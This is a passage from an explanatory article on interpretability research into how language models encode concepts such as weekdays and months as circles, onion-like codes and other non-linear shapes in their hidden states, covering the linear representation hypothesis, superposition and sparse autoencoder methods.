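# Circular token representations and other non-linear geometry in the hidden states of language models

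## Hidden states, features and the linear representation hypothesis

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and revises them in stages. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute, search hidden states for recognisable concepts. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction, so that a hidden state further along the direction expresses more of the concept. But the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and other concepts form helices, curves or spheres.

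The straight-line picture is called the linear representation hypothesis, and many of the field's tools rely on it. How much circular representations contradict the hypothesis depends on exactly what it claims, which takes a few terms to state.

### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. An example input is "Two days from Monday is", the core of a prompt that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used to test several models in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

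A fixed procedure first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and here it produces five. The model has a learned table that gives each token in its vocabulary a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. The vector for "Monday" is the starting point. The vector (3, 1) can be drawn on paper as an arrow that goes three units across and one up. A vector with 4,000 entries is the same kind of object in a space with 4,000 dimensions, which nobody can draw. Small models use vectors with hundreds of entries, and large models use vectors with tens of thousands.

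Next come the layers, often several dozen of them. Each has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token position on its own. Attention only runs backwards, so the vector at "Monday" can pick up something from "Two days from" but nothing from "is". Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes a new one and adds it to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream, and point out that information in it persists until some later layer actively deletes it. (Transformers also rescale the vector before each step, which mostly leaves this picture intact.)

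A hidden state is the running sum at one token position after one layer. A 32-layer model therefore produces 160 hidden states for a five-token input, so "the model's representation of Monday" is ambiguous unless the token position and layer are specified.

The prediction comes from the last position, the one at "is". The model compares the final vector there with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the matching entries and add up the results, so that (3, 1) · (2, 4) = 6 + 4 = 10. That number is the token's score. The softmax function then raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which yields probabilities that sum to one. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, write the whole step as

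p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where x is the text so far, f(x) the final vector, g(y) the output vector of token y, and the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary held only "Wednesday", "Tuesday" and "Friday", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter.

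### Directions, subspaces and linear maps

Two vectors have the same direction if one is a positive multiple of the other, as with (3, 1) and (6, 2). The dot product of a hidden state with a vector of length one measures how far the hidden state extends in that vector's direction, and a dot product of zero means that two vectors are at right angles. A subspace is a flat region through the origin, such as a line or a plane. Two directions that don't lie on the same line span a plane, which can lie at any angle in a 4,000-dimensional space. A map is linear if mapping a sum of vectors gives the same result as mapping each vector and adding the results, and if scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. Rotating, stretching and projecting onto a plane are linear, while bending is not.

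The individual numbers in a hidden state mean little by themselves. Elhage and colleagues note that if one rotated the entire residual stream, and rotated every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically even though all its hidden states would contain different numbers. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions and subspaces rather than trying to interpret individual entries.

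### Tools for looking and tools for intervening

Researchers usually visualize hidden states with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Projecting the hidden states at the day token from many prompts onto the top two directions gives a scatter plot that shows where the seven days sit relative to each other. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that PCA needs a fixed notion of length and angle to rank directions by variance. Stretching the space along one axis can change which direction comes first, even though it neither adds nor removes information.

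A linear probe is a linear map from the hidden state to the value of a concept that the researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher fits it on labelled examples and then tests it on new ones. The choice of concept can determine the result. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nanda and colleagues probed a model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes for black against white discs were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99%. A probe can also output two numbers. Engels and colleagues assign each day of the week a number α and fit a probe that maps the day's hidden state to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7) on a circle.

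A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that is trained without labels. It converts a hidden state into a very long list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state as a sum of the dictionary vectors that correspond to the non-zero entries. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt state and the number of non-zero entries. Researchers read the passages on which a dictionary vector is active and try to name what those passages have in common. *Representational Capacity*, a 2026 paper on how many features a transformer can hold, mentions a vector for last names and another for legal terms and court references. Even a very large dictionary can miss most of the features in the hidden states. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe one with 13 million features that covered some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, although Claude, the model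 under study, had information about individual small coffee shops in them.

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs hidden states from single directions, so it returns single directions even where the model uses a plane. To find a circular representation, researchers therefore have to recognize that several of these directions belong together.

Unlike these methods, activation patching changes the computation. A researcher runs the model on "Two days from Friday is" and saves the hidden state at "Friday" after, for example, the fifth layer. The researcher then runs the model on "Two days from Monday is", replaces the hidden state at "Monday" after the same layer with the saved one, and runs the remaining layers. If the top prediction changes from "Wednesday" to "Sunday", that hidden state carries information about the day that the model uses for its prediction. Replacing only the part of the hidden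 state that lies in a chosen plane tests whether that part is enough to change the prediction.

Steering is a cruder method, in which researchers add a multiple of some vector to the hidden state and observe the output. In the best-known case, which Lee and colleagues cite, Anthropic's researchers increased the strength of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to write more about the bridge. The vector is often the average hidden state over texts that show a concept minus the average over texts that do not. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that this vector can also capture anything else that co-occurs with the concept in those texts. If most of the cheerful examples mention cats, the "cheerful" vector will partly represent cats too.

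A direction that is good for reading a concept from a hidden state can be the wrong one for writing it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make this point with the concepts "cat" and "happy". Suppose a model stores "cat" as multiples of (1, 0) and "happy" as multiples of (1, 1). A text with three units of cat and two of happy gets the vector (5, 2). Its dot product with (1, 0), the direction that stores cat, is 5, which is too high because happy contributes 2. Its dot product with (1, −1) is 3, the correct amount of cat, because (1, −1) is at right angles to (1, 1). For a related reason, Yao and colleagues treat probes and steering vectors as different kinds of mathematical object, and conclude that evidence about one does not automatically support a claim about the other.

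### The linear representation hypothesis

Engels and colleagues split the hypothesis into two claims. One is that every feature, meaning every property of the input that the model encodes, lies along a one-dimensional line. The other is that a hidden state is a sparse sum of such features, where "sparse" means that only a few of the many available features are present at once. In symbols,

h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + xₘvₘ

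where each v is a fixed direction that belongs to one feature and each x is the strength of that feature, which is zero for most features on most texts. At the token "Monday", the non-zero terms might include a direction for weekdays, one for capitalised words, and whatever attention brought over from "Two days from".

The claim that a hidden state is a sum of features does not imply the claim that each feature lies along a line, since a term in the sum could also be a point in a plane. Anthropic's Chris Olah conceded in 2024 that the lab's influential 2022 definition had conflated the two claims.

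The idea of meaningful directions grew out of work on word vectors. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, on 320 million words of broadcast news. The networks were trained only to predict words and were not taught any grammar. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig found that pairs of words in the same relation differ by roughly the same vector, so "apple" minus "apples" is close to "car" minus "cars", and King − Man + Woman is very close to Queen. They also tested the vectors on 8,000 grammatical questions of the form "see is to saw as return is to what?". Using the best vectors, they answered 39.6% correctly, compared with a small fraction of one percent for guessing.

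Later work found that constant offsets exist but are less consistent than the famous examples suggest. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) observed that picking the nearest neighbour of the third word may give the right answer whatever the offset is, because words such as "scream" and "screaming" are already close together. The standard test also excludes the three question words from the candidate answers, which raises scores drastically according to *Sentence Analogies* (2020). GloVe, a popular set of word vectors from 2014, scored 75% on one set of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. Lee and colleagues take this drop as a sign that results depend heavily on the relation and the dataset.

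### Superposition

Work on word vectors suggested that features are represented as directions, but did not explain how a few thousand dimensions could hold all the features a model needs. In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can all be at right angles to each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that networks instead use directions that are nearly at right angles, because the number of these grows exponentially with n. A network can then represent more features than it has dimensions, which the paper calls superposition. Because the directions overlap slightly, a feature that is present also produces weak signals for several others, an effect called interference. If features are rare, however, they seldom occur together, and a non-linear step can filter out the weak signals.

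They showed the effect in tiny networks that had to squeeze five features into two dimensions and recover them afterwards. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. (The pentagon looks like a relative of the weekday circle and is not one. The five features had nothing to do with each other, so their order around the ring has no meaning.)

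Suppose that a model has m features and that at most k of them are present at once. Garg and colleagues proved that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for linear probes to read every feature with small error, and that not many fewer will do. Superposition is attractive because this number grows only logarithmically with m, so squaring the number of features doubles the dimensions needed for a given k. With non-linear decoding, roughly k log(m/k) dimensions suffice. Linear readability is therefore a stronger assumption than linear storage, and it requires considerably more dimensions when many features are present together.

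The 2022 paper also gave a reason to expect networks to represent features as directions. Linear maps make up most of a network's arithmetic, so if a feature has its own direction, a neuron in the next layer can select it in a single step. A non-linear code would take several layers to decode. Elhage and colleagues accepted that such codes are possible, but their intuition was that they are generally inefficient. This argument doesn't rule out that another shape is more convenient for some concepts.

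Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025, many of which assume the hypothesis to justify a method. They also discuss Smith's 2024 distinction between a strong version, in which all features are directions, and a weak version, in which some are. A single concept shown to be represented another way is enough to refute the strong version, but nothing can refute the weak version, because its defenders can always reply that the concept is not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify the model, layer, concept and dataset every time they invoke the hypothesis. That seems right, because in the Othello case, changing only the concept improved the probes from mediocre to nearly perfect.

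### Four questions about a shape

Suppose someone reports that a model's hidden states for the days of the week form a circle. PCA plots, probes and sparse autoencoders can establish the shape, but not that the model uses it, because later layers may ignore information present in a hidden state, as Lee and colleagues stress. Establishing that the model uses the shape requires patching and steering, or reverse-engineering the whole computation. Evidence about why the shape arises during training comes from the statistics of text and from models that researchers train on data they control. Determining whether another model must have the same shape, even if it assigns the same probabilities to every next token as the first, requires a proof, because measuring more models could not settle the question.

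## How a circular representation differs from a linear one

Researchers call a representation non-linear for three largely unrelated reasons. A feature may need a plane or a higher-dimensional subspace because no single direction can hold all its values. Its values may lie on a curve within that subspace, such as a circle. The model may also store information in a way that no fixed subspace isolates. The circle formed by the days of the week is non-linear in the first two senses but not the third, because a fixed plane isolates it. Researchers can therefore agree on the circle's shape but disagree about whether the representation is linear.

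### Seven days in a plane

If we number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, a circular representation can place day k at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). Consecutive days are then separated by an angle of 2π/7, which is a seventh of a full turn, or about 51 degrees.

| Day | k | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | 1 | (0.623, 0.782) |
| Wednesday | 2 | (−0.223, 0.975) |
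| Thursday | 3 | (−0.901, 0.434) |
| Friday | 4 | (−0.901, −0.434) |
| Saturday | 5 | (−0.223, −0.975) |
| Sunday | 6 | (0.623, −0.782) |

In a real model, these coordinates are what remains after projecting a hidden state onto the plane.

A linear classifier can pick out any one day. The dot product with Monday's vector is 1 for Monday, 0.623 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the other four days, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. The same threshold works for every other day because the days are evenly spaced around the circle. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), a study of image and text encoders, calls this property linear separability and warns that it does not guarantee consistent directions for changing a concept.

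No single direction gives the order of the week, because the week is a cycle and a line has two ends. Along the direction (1, 0), which points toward Monday, Tuesday ties with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. Tilting the direction slightly toward Tuesday breaks the ties and produces the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Every other tie-free direction produces the same interleaving, but starts from a different day or runs the other way round the week. Two non-parallel directions are enough, because a day's projections onto them together determine its angle on the circle.

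Vector arithmetic of the King − Man + Woman kind also fails, because the seven steps between consecutive days have the same length but point in different directions. For example, the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.377, 0.782), while the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.868). Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Tuesday gives (0.246, 1.564), and the nearest day to that point is correctly Wednesday. Adding it again should give Thursday, but the point moves further along the same straight line, and the nearest day remains Wednesday however many times the step is repeated.

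What does work for every day is a rotation by a seventh of a turn:

(x, y) → (0.623x − 0.782y, 0.782x + 0.623y)

If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, rotating the circle by one-seventh of a turn takes each day to the next, including Sunday to Monday. A rotation is a linear map, so a single weight matrix could carry it out. "Three days later" is the same rotation applied three times, which is also linear.

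Things change when the number of days varies too, as in prompts that combine any starting day with any duration. Suppose that the starting day has angle a and the duration has angle b on a circle of its own. The answer lies at angle a + b, and its coordinates are

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

Every term multiplies a number from the day by a number from the duration. A linear map cannot compute these products because it can only add a value that depends on the day to one that depends on the duration. Switching the start from Monday to Tuesday would therefore change the answer's first coordinate by the same amount for every duration. For a duration of zero, the coordinate falls from 1 to 0.623, but for a duration of three, the answer moves from Thursday to Friday and the coordinate stays at −0.901. A model that adds angles this way therefore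 needs attention or an MLP to compute the products, or something close to them. When the duration is fixed, cos b and sin b are constants and the formula reduces to a rotation.

### A flat plane with a curved set of values

The plane containing the circle is linear. Yao and colleagues describe a one-dimensional feature as a line and a k-dimensional one as a k-dimensional subspace, and observe that an invertible linear map preserves both. They therefore count the circles for days and months as compatible with linearity, although each needs more than one direction. Such a map can turn the circle into an ellipse, but the days keep their order around it, and "one day later" is still a linear map.

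A circular representation can still satisfy a definition based on directions. *Do vision models know that three is three?* defines a concept direction for each pair of values, from value a to value b. If the weekdays have the same positions in their plane in every sentence, adding (−0.377, 0.782) always turns Monday into Tuesday, so that pair has a consistent direction. The circle fails only the stricter requirement that one direction work for every step of the week.

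On a circle of radius 1 with the seven days evenly spaced, the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday lies inside the circle, 0.90 from the centre. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, and the average of all seven days is the centre itself, where there is no day. Unlike a linear subspace, the circle doesn't contain these averages, and the geometry doesn't determine what a model would do with a hidden state placed at one of them.

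### Onion codes

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a much more radical departure from linearity in small recurrent networks, which they describe in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single hidden state as their memory. They trained the networks to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. The hidden states had between 48 and 1,024 dimensions. The smallest networks repeated 95% of the sequences without error, and those with 128 dimensions or more repeated nearly all of them.

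The team first guessed that each position in the sequence had its own subspace. To test this, they trained a rotation of the hidden state and an assignment of its dimensions to positions. They then replaced one position's dimensions with values from another sequence and checked whether the network output the right mixture of the two sequences. This worked every time for the largest networks and 91% of the time at 512 dimensions, but almost never at 128 or below. A second guess, that the networks stored overlapping pairs of neighbouring tokens, explained the mid-sized networks. But it also failed at 48 and 64 dimensions, with 1% accuracy.

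What the smallest networks had learned was to store position as magnitude. As the sequence goes on, the gates that let new input into the hidden state close gradually, so each token enters at a smaller scale than the one before. Suppose that token A has the vector (1, 0), token B has (0, 1), and the scales are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A then becomes

1·(1, 0) + 0.1·(0, 1) + 0.01·(1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

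To read the sequence back, the network outputs the largest component, A. It receives that output as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves (0.01, 0.1). B is now the largest, so the network outputs B, and then the second A. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to get at the next.

No subspace can isolate the third position here, because the direction (1, 0) holds the A from both the first and third positions, much as the number 1.01 holds both a units digit and a hundredths digit. The same difficulty appeared in the 64-dimensional networks, where neither a linear probe nor an MLP probe that predicted all positions at once could recover the sequence. Probes that removed one token at a time could recover it.

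The team also edited the codes directly. To change the token at a position, they added the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, multiplied by a learned scale for that position. This succeeded 87% of the time at 64 dimensions, but only 21% in a control without the exponential and linear adjustment of the scale. So the onion code is still a sum of vectors and can be edited by addition. It is an extreme case of the gap Garg and colleagues describe between storing features linearly and being able to read them linearly.

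A successful edit is weak evidence for an onion code on its own, because the same edit also worked 94% of the time on the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position. The case for onion codes in the small networks also depends on the failure of the subspace swaps. The swapping method doesn't seem to have caused that failure, because it worked on control networks of the same small size that did not receive their own output as input.

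Csordás and colleagues suggest that the small networks used the onion code because they had too few dimensions to give each token in each position its own direction. Thirty tokens in every possible position would need about 300 distinguishable directions in 64 dimensions, while the onion code needs only 30 directions at different scales. Large language models also have too few dimensions for everything they represent, so they could develop similar codes, but the team did not test any transformers. Tokens stored in an onion code can be accessed only in sequence, which makes it a poor general-purpose memory.

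### Reducible and irreducible features

Any two unrelated one-dimensional features span a plane, so spanning a plane does not show that a feature needs two dimensions. Engels and colleagues wanted a definition that would include the weekday circle and exclude such pairs.

They define a feature as a function f that assigns a point in a space of d dimensions to each input in some subset of all inputs. On that subset the feature is active. The weekday feature is active on weekday tokens and assigns each a point in the plane. To test whether such a feature is really two smaller ones, rotate and shift its points,

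f → Rf + c = (a, b)

where R is a rotation, c is a constant vector, and a and b are two groups of coordinates. The feature is reducible if some choice of R and c makes either of the following true.

- **The parts are independent.** The joint distribution factorises, p(a, b) = p(a) p(b), so knowing a gives no information about b. Latitude and longitude are the standard example. They occur together whenever a text mentions a place, but Engels and colleagues see no reason to treat them as one feature.
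- **The parts do not always occur together.** With some probability w, b is exactly zero, so part of the distribution occupies fewer dimensions than the whole. An example is a code for dog breeds that gives each breed its own direction. A token about a poodle is not about a beagle, so the beagle coordinate is zero for almost every dog.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into lower-dimensional features that are independent or that never occur together. In practice, hidden states are noisy and samples are finite, so it is almost never clear-cut whether these exact conditions hold. Even latitude and longitude are not quite independent, because there are no cities in the oceans. Engels and colleagues therefore replaced each condition with a numerical score.

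The separability index measures how far the parts are from independence:

S(f) = min I(a; b), where I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and the minimum is over all rotations. If the mutual information is still high at the best rotation, the feature does not separate into independent parts. For features in a plane, Engels and colleagues tried 1,000 angles and estimated the probabilities by counting the points in each cell of a 40-by-40 grid.

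The ε-mixture index measures how much of the distribution collapses into fewer dimensions:

M_ε(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

The direction v and the constant c, which is now a single number, define a line in the plane. P is the fraction of points within a narrow strip around the line, and the square root makes the strip's width proportional to the typical distance of points from the line. The maximum is taken over all lines. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M. One synthetic cloud in the paper had 64% of its points within a strip, so it is probably a mixture, and another had 18%.

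For the seven days at the exact points in the table, even the best rotation leaves the coordinates with 1.95 bits of mutual information, out of the 2.81 bits needed to specify a day. Independent coordinates would have none. With ε = 0.1, the best strip contains two of the seven days, so M is 2/7, or 29%. If a model gave each day its own perpendicular direction, as in the dog-breed code, the Monday coordinate would be zero on the other six days and M would be 6/7, or 86%. Both arrangements distinguish all seven days, so irreducibility depends on how the model arranges a concept, not just on the concept.

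Taken literally, the exact definition counts seven isolated points, one for each day of the week, as reducible, because a line through Thursday and Friday contains two sevenths of the distribution. A continuous circle has no such line, and its mixture index M is about 22%. Engels and colleagues note that points between the days would lower the index and make them more confident that the model represents time as a continuous quantity.

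The indices depend on where the points are, but not on which day each point represents. If Monday and Thursday swapped places in the table, S and M would stay the same, even though the points would no longer follow the order of the week. The indices are also sensitive to how one measures lengths and angles, which matters when comparing models.

### Superposition with planes instead of lines

With irreducible features defined, Engels and colleagues could restate the superposition hypothesis. Their multi-dimensional version keeps the sparse sum, but replaces each feature's strength with a point in a low-dimensional space and its direction with a matrix:

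h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + Vₘfₘ

Each fᵢ is an irreducible feature with one or more dimensions and is inactive on most inputs. The matrix Vᵢ maps it into its own line, plane or larger subspace of the hidden state. As in ordinary superposition, these subspaces need only be nearly orthogonal, which here means that unit vectors from different subspaces have a dot product of at most some small δ. One-dimensional features are a special case, so the new hypothesis extends the old one.

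Planes use more dimensions than lines, but Engels and colleagues proved that the number of almost perpendicular subspaces that fit into a hidden state still grows exponentially with the hidden state's dimension. In their construction, the exponent is inversely proportional to the square of the features' dimension. Their upper bound on the number of subspaces is exponentially larger, so they could not establish whether a better arrangement exists. If their construction is close to optimal, a model would be under strong pressure to fit each feature into as few dimensions as it can.

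### The argument over the title

The paper first appeared in May 2024 under the title *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. Within three months it had prompted several responses, based on different interpretations of "linear".

Chris Olah of Anthropic argued in July that the important question is whether features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, whatever their dimension. This requires that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature changes only its intensity. A circular representation can meet both conditions. The model adds the vector for Tuesday to whatever else the hidden state contains. Lengthening that vector represents Tuesday more strongly, while changing its angle changes the day. Each ray from the centre therefore has a fixed meaning, and the circle can be treated as an infinite family of one-dimensional features. On this view, most existing methods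 would need little change to handle multi-dimensional features. If features were not mathematically linear, however, even basic questions about how to interpret a model's weights would be open again.

Olah was tentative about all this and noted that neighbouring points on a circle are close to parallel, so the model can't easily read one without picking up the other. In the seven-day example, Tuesday scores 0.623 on the Monday reading, and with twelve months on a circle the overlap between neighbours rises to 0.866. A model might therefore bend the curve into further dimensions to keep its values apart, so what looks like noise around a clean circle in a PCA plot could be helping the model distinguish them.

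Csordás and colleagues accepted this division in August. They split the hypothesis into two claims, that features are directions and that features are one-dimensional, and wrote that Engels and colleagues had challenged only the second. Their own result, the onion code, challenges the first. It passes Olah's addition test because it combines tokens by addition, but it fails his scaling test because a token vector at a tenth of the size represents the same token in a later position rather than a weaker version of it.

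Jake Mendel had taken a different view in June, in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. (SAE stands for sparse autoencoder.) Mendel was interested in the fact that the days of the week are in order, more than in their sharing a subspace or having similar vectors. Superposition explains why feature vectors overlap at all, but not why Tuesday overlaps more with Monday than with Friday. Mendel imagined someone with a perfect sparse autoencoder and a perfect verbal description of every feature in it. A colleague who knew only when each feature was active, and placed the vectors at random, would build a hidden-state space with the same features but no circle, so it would lack something the model can use.

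Adding how strongly each pair of features correlates could repair the description, as Mendel acknowledged. A reviewer of the post on the Alignment Forum later objected that this concedes too much, because a full table of correlations contains nearly all the information in the vectors. The objection seems fair, because the table would reproduce the circle without explaining why the days form one.

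The ICLR version of the paper is titled *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, which fits Olah's distinction and describes the evidence better. Usage remains unsettled, though. In 2026, Lee and colleagues listed circles alongside onion codes as counterexamples to the strong hypothesis that all features are linear directions. That is correct if a direction has to be one-dimensional, but it groups very different cases together. A linear probe with two outputs can recover the weekday circle, while even an MLP probe failed on the onion code.

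Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical, so the two indices do not test whether a model uses the plane.

Engels and colleagues also considered a definition based on interventions. It uses a fixed set of prompts, such as all combinations of a weekday and a duration. The researcher looks for the smallest subspace where patching in the values from another prompt always makes the model give that prompt's answer. If this subspace has more than one dimension, the representation counts as multi-dimensional in the model's computation. Engels and colleagues kept the statistical version as their main definition because the interventional one requires a researcher to choose the prompts in advance, whereas the statistical indices can also screen features that nobody has thought to look for.

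## Observation: circles, curves and spheres in trained models

To apply their two indices to a real model, Engels and colleagues needed a way to find candidate features without first guessing the concepts. They used sparse autoencoders, in which a feature that occupies a plane should produce a group of dictionary vectors that lie in that plane.

### Finding circles by clustering dictionary vectors

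The search has four steps:

1. Group the dictionary vectors by cosine similarity, which is their dot product after scaling both to length one. In the simplest version, link every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold and treat each connected set as a group.
2. Run the sparse autoencoder on many hidden states, but rebuild each one from the vectors of a single group. Skip the hidden states on which no vector in the group is active.
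3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt points and project them onto planes formed by the top components.
4. Inspect the plots by eye, or compute the separability and mixture indices in each plane and average them.

The first step relies on a side effect of the sparsity penalty. Two dictionary vectors are enough to span the plane of a circle, but a sparse autoencoder with only those two would need both for nearly every point, which the penalty discourages. If the dictionary has room for many vectors around the circle, one vector close to a point's angle is almost enough. With ten evenly spaced vectors and only the nearest one active, the largest error is 31% of the radius. With sixty vectors, it is 5%. Training therefore tends to spread many vectors around the circle. Neighbouring vectors have similar directions, so they fall into the same group, and chains of neighbours connect even vectors on opposite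 sides of the circle.

Engels and colleagues tested this on artificial data. When they trained a sparse autoencoder with two dictionary vectors on a single circle, it used both for every point. With ten, the vectors spread around the circle and only some were active on each point. They then made ten-dimensional data in which every point lay on one of two circles in perpendicular planes, and the search recovered both circles almost exactly. This was an easy test, since no point combined the two circles and they told the clustering algorithm to look for two groups.

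The first real model was GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Engels and colleagues took an existing sparse autoencoder for layer 7, sorted its roughly 25,000 dictionary vectors into 1,000 groups, and inspected about 500 of them by eye. One group showed the days of the week in order around a loop, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. They ranked all 1,000 groups by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index, which put the days 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. Combining the indices differently put them 8th, 105th and 12th. The indices are therefore useful for drawing up a shortlist, but they do not single out circles, and a reasonable change in the scoring can push a very clear circle, such as the months, out of the top hundred.

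Each loop is closer to a cone than a flat circle, with weak examples near the tip and strong ones near the wide rim. The loop usually appears in the second and third principal components because the first measures intensity. In those two components, the loop's radius also reflects intensity. This fits Olah's view that a vector's length on such a circle encodes intensity.

For Mistral 7B, a larger model with 32 layers, the team trained its own sparse autoencoders with 65,536 dictionary vectors each. The clustering method used for GPT-2 was too slow for so many vectors, so they linked each vector in the layer 8 dictionary to its two nearest neighbours and cut every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5. Neighbours in an evenly spaced ring of seven have a similarity of 0.62, so such a ring would survive the cut. The remaining links formed about 2,700 groups, of which the team inspected about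 2,000. The days and months turned up again, this time with tokens about the weekend between Saturday and Sunday, and tokens about winter between December and January.

Nothing else in Mistral was both interpretable and clearly irreducible. About 2,500 inspected groups across the two models yielded five loops, all about the calendar. Engels and colleagues did not know why they found so few. They may have failed to interpret some high-scoring groups, most such features may need more than two dimensions, their clustering may have been too weak, or there may not be many to find. Yedidia had found an earlier example in 2023, showing that the vectors GPT-2 uses to mark token positions form a helix, which looks like a circle from one end. Those vectors represent a place in the text rather than a concept that the text mentions.

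### How sparse autoencoders break up curves

Later work suggests that weak clustering was at least part of the explanation. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how sparse autoencoders represent a concept whose values lie on a curve or surface (a feature manifold). They distinguish several outcomes. In compact capture, a few dictionary vectors span the space that contains the curve, and the same few are active all along it. In shattering, each vector is active only on its own stretch of the curve. In dilution, many redundant vectors with overlapping stretches are active together, and no small set accounts for the whole curve.

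Compact capture is possible in principle. Bhalla and colleagues proved that an idealised sparse decoder achieves it for a shape that occupies k dimensions if reconstruction is good, k dictionary vectors span the shape's space, and every pair of vectors in the dictionary has an absolute cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3. But the sparsity penalty tends to produce dictionaries that surround a circle with closely spaced vectors, and neighbouring vectors then have cosine similarities far above this limit.

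The team then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the hidden states. For each concept, they added dictionary vectors one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the reconstruction. The improvement levelled off only after they had added many more vectors than the shape has dimensions, which indicates dilution. Along the curve for years, for example, some dictionary vectors were active for years that share a last digit, while others were active for a particular decade. A researcher who inspected any one of these vectors would have little reason to suspect a curve.

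Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether cosine similarity can group the dictionary vectors that belong to the same concept. They took the three most relevant vectors for each of three concepts (days, colours and temperature) and compared five measures of how closely two vectors are related. Cosine similarity did not separate the concepts. Measuring how often one vector is active when another is active did separate them. So did an Ising model, a tool from statistical physics that estimates how strongly each pair of vectors tends to be active together, or to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other vectors.

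This result and the discovery of the weekday circle by cosine similarity are both consistent with a search that works when the dictionary covers a loop densely and misses shapes that it covers thinly. The weekday search used chains of neighbours, and picking only three vectors breaks the chain. Three vectors spaced evenly around a circle are 120 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of −0.5, so they look unrelated or opposed. When Bhalla and colleagues ran the Ising version on the Llama dictionary without labels, it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a previously unreported group for the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. They still regard the method as a workaround, because some dictionary vectors respond to several concepts and blur the groups.

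### Testing named shapes against each other

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can skip the dictionary and ask directly which shape fits best. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turned this into a contest between candidates. One set of prompts names three people, gives the date on which each of them did something, and asks who did it first. The researcher converts each date to a number between 0 and 1 and chooses a shape, which fixes how far apart any two dates should be. If δ is the gap between two dates as a fraction of a year, a line requires a distance of δ, while a circle requires

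d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ))

so that 31 December and 1 January almost coincide and dates half a year apart are at the maximum distance of 2. The method then finds the linear map W from hidden states to three dimensions that best reproduces these distances, and measures the remaining error on examples that it did not use for fitting:

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

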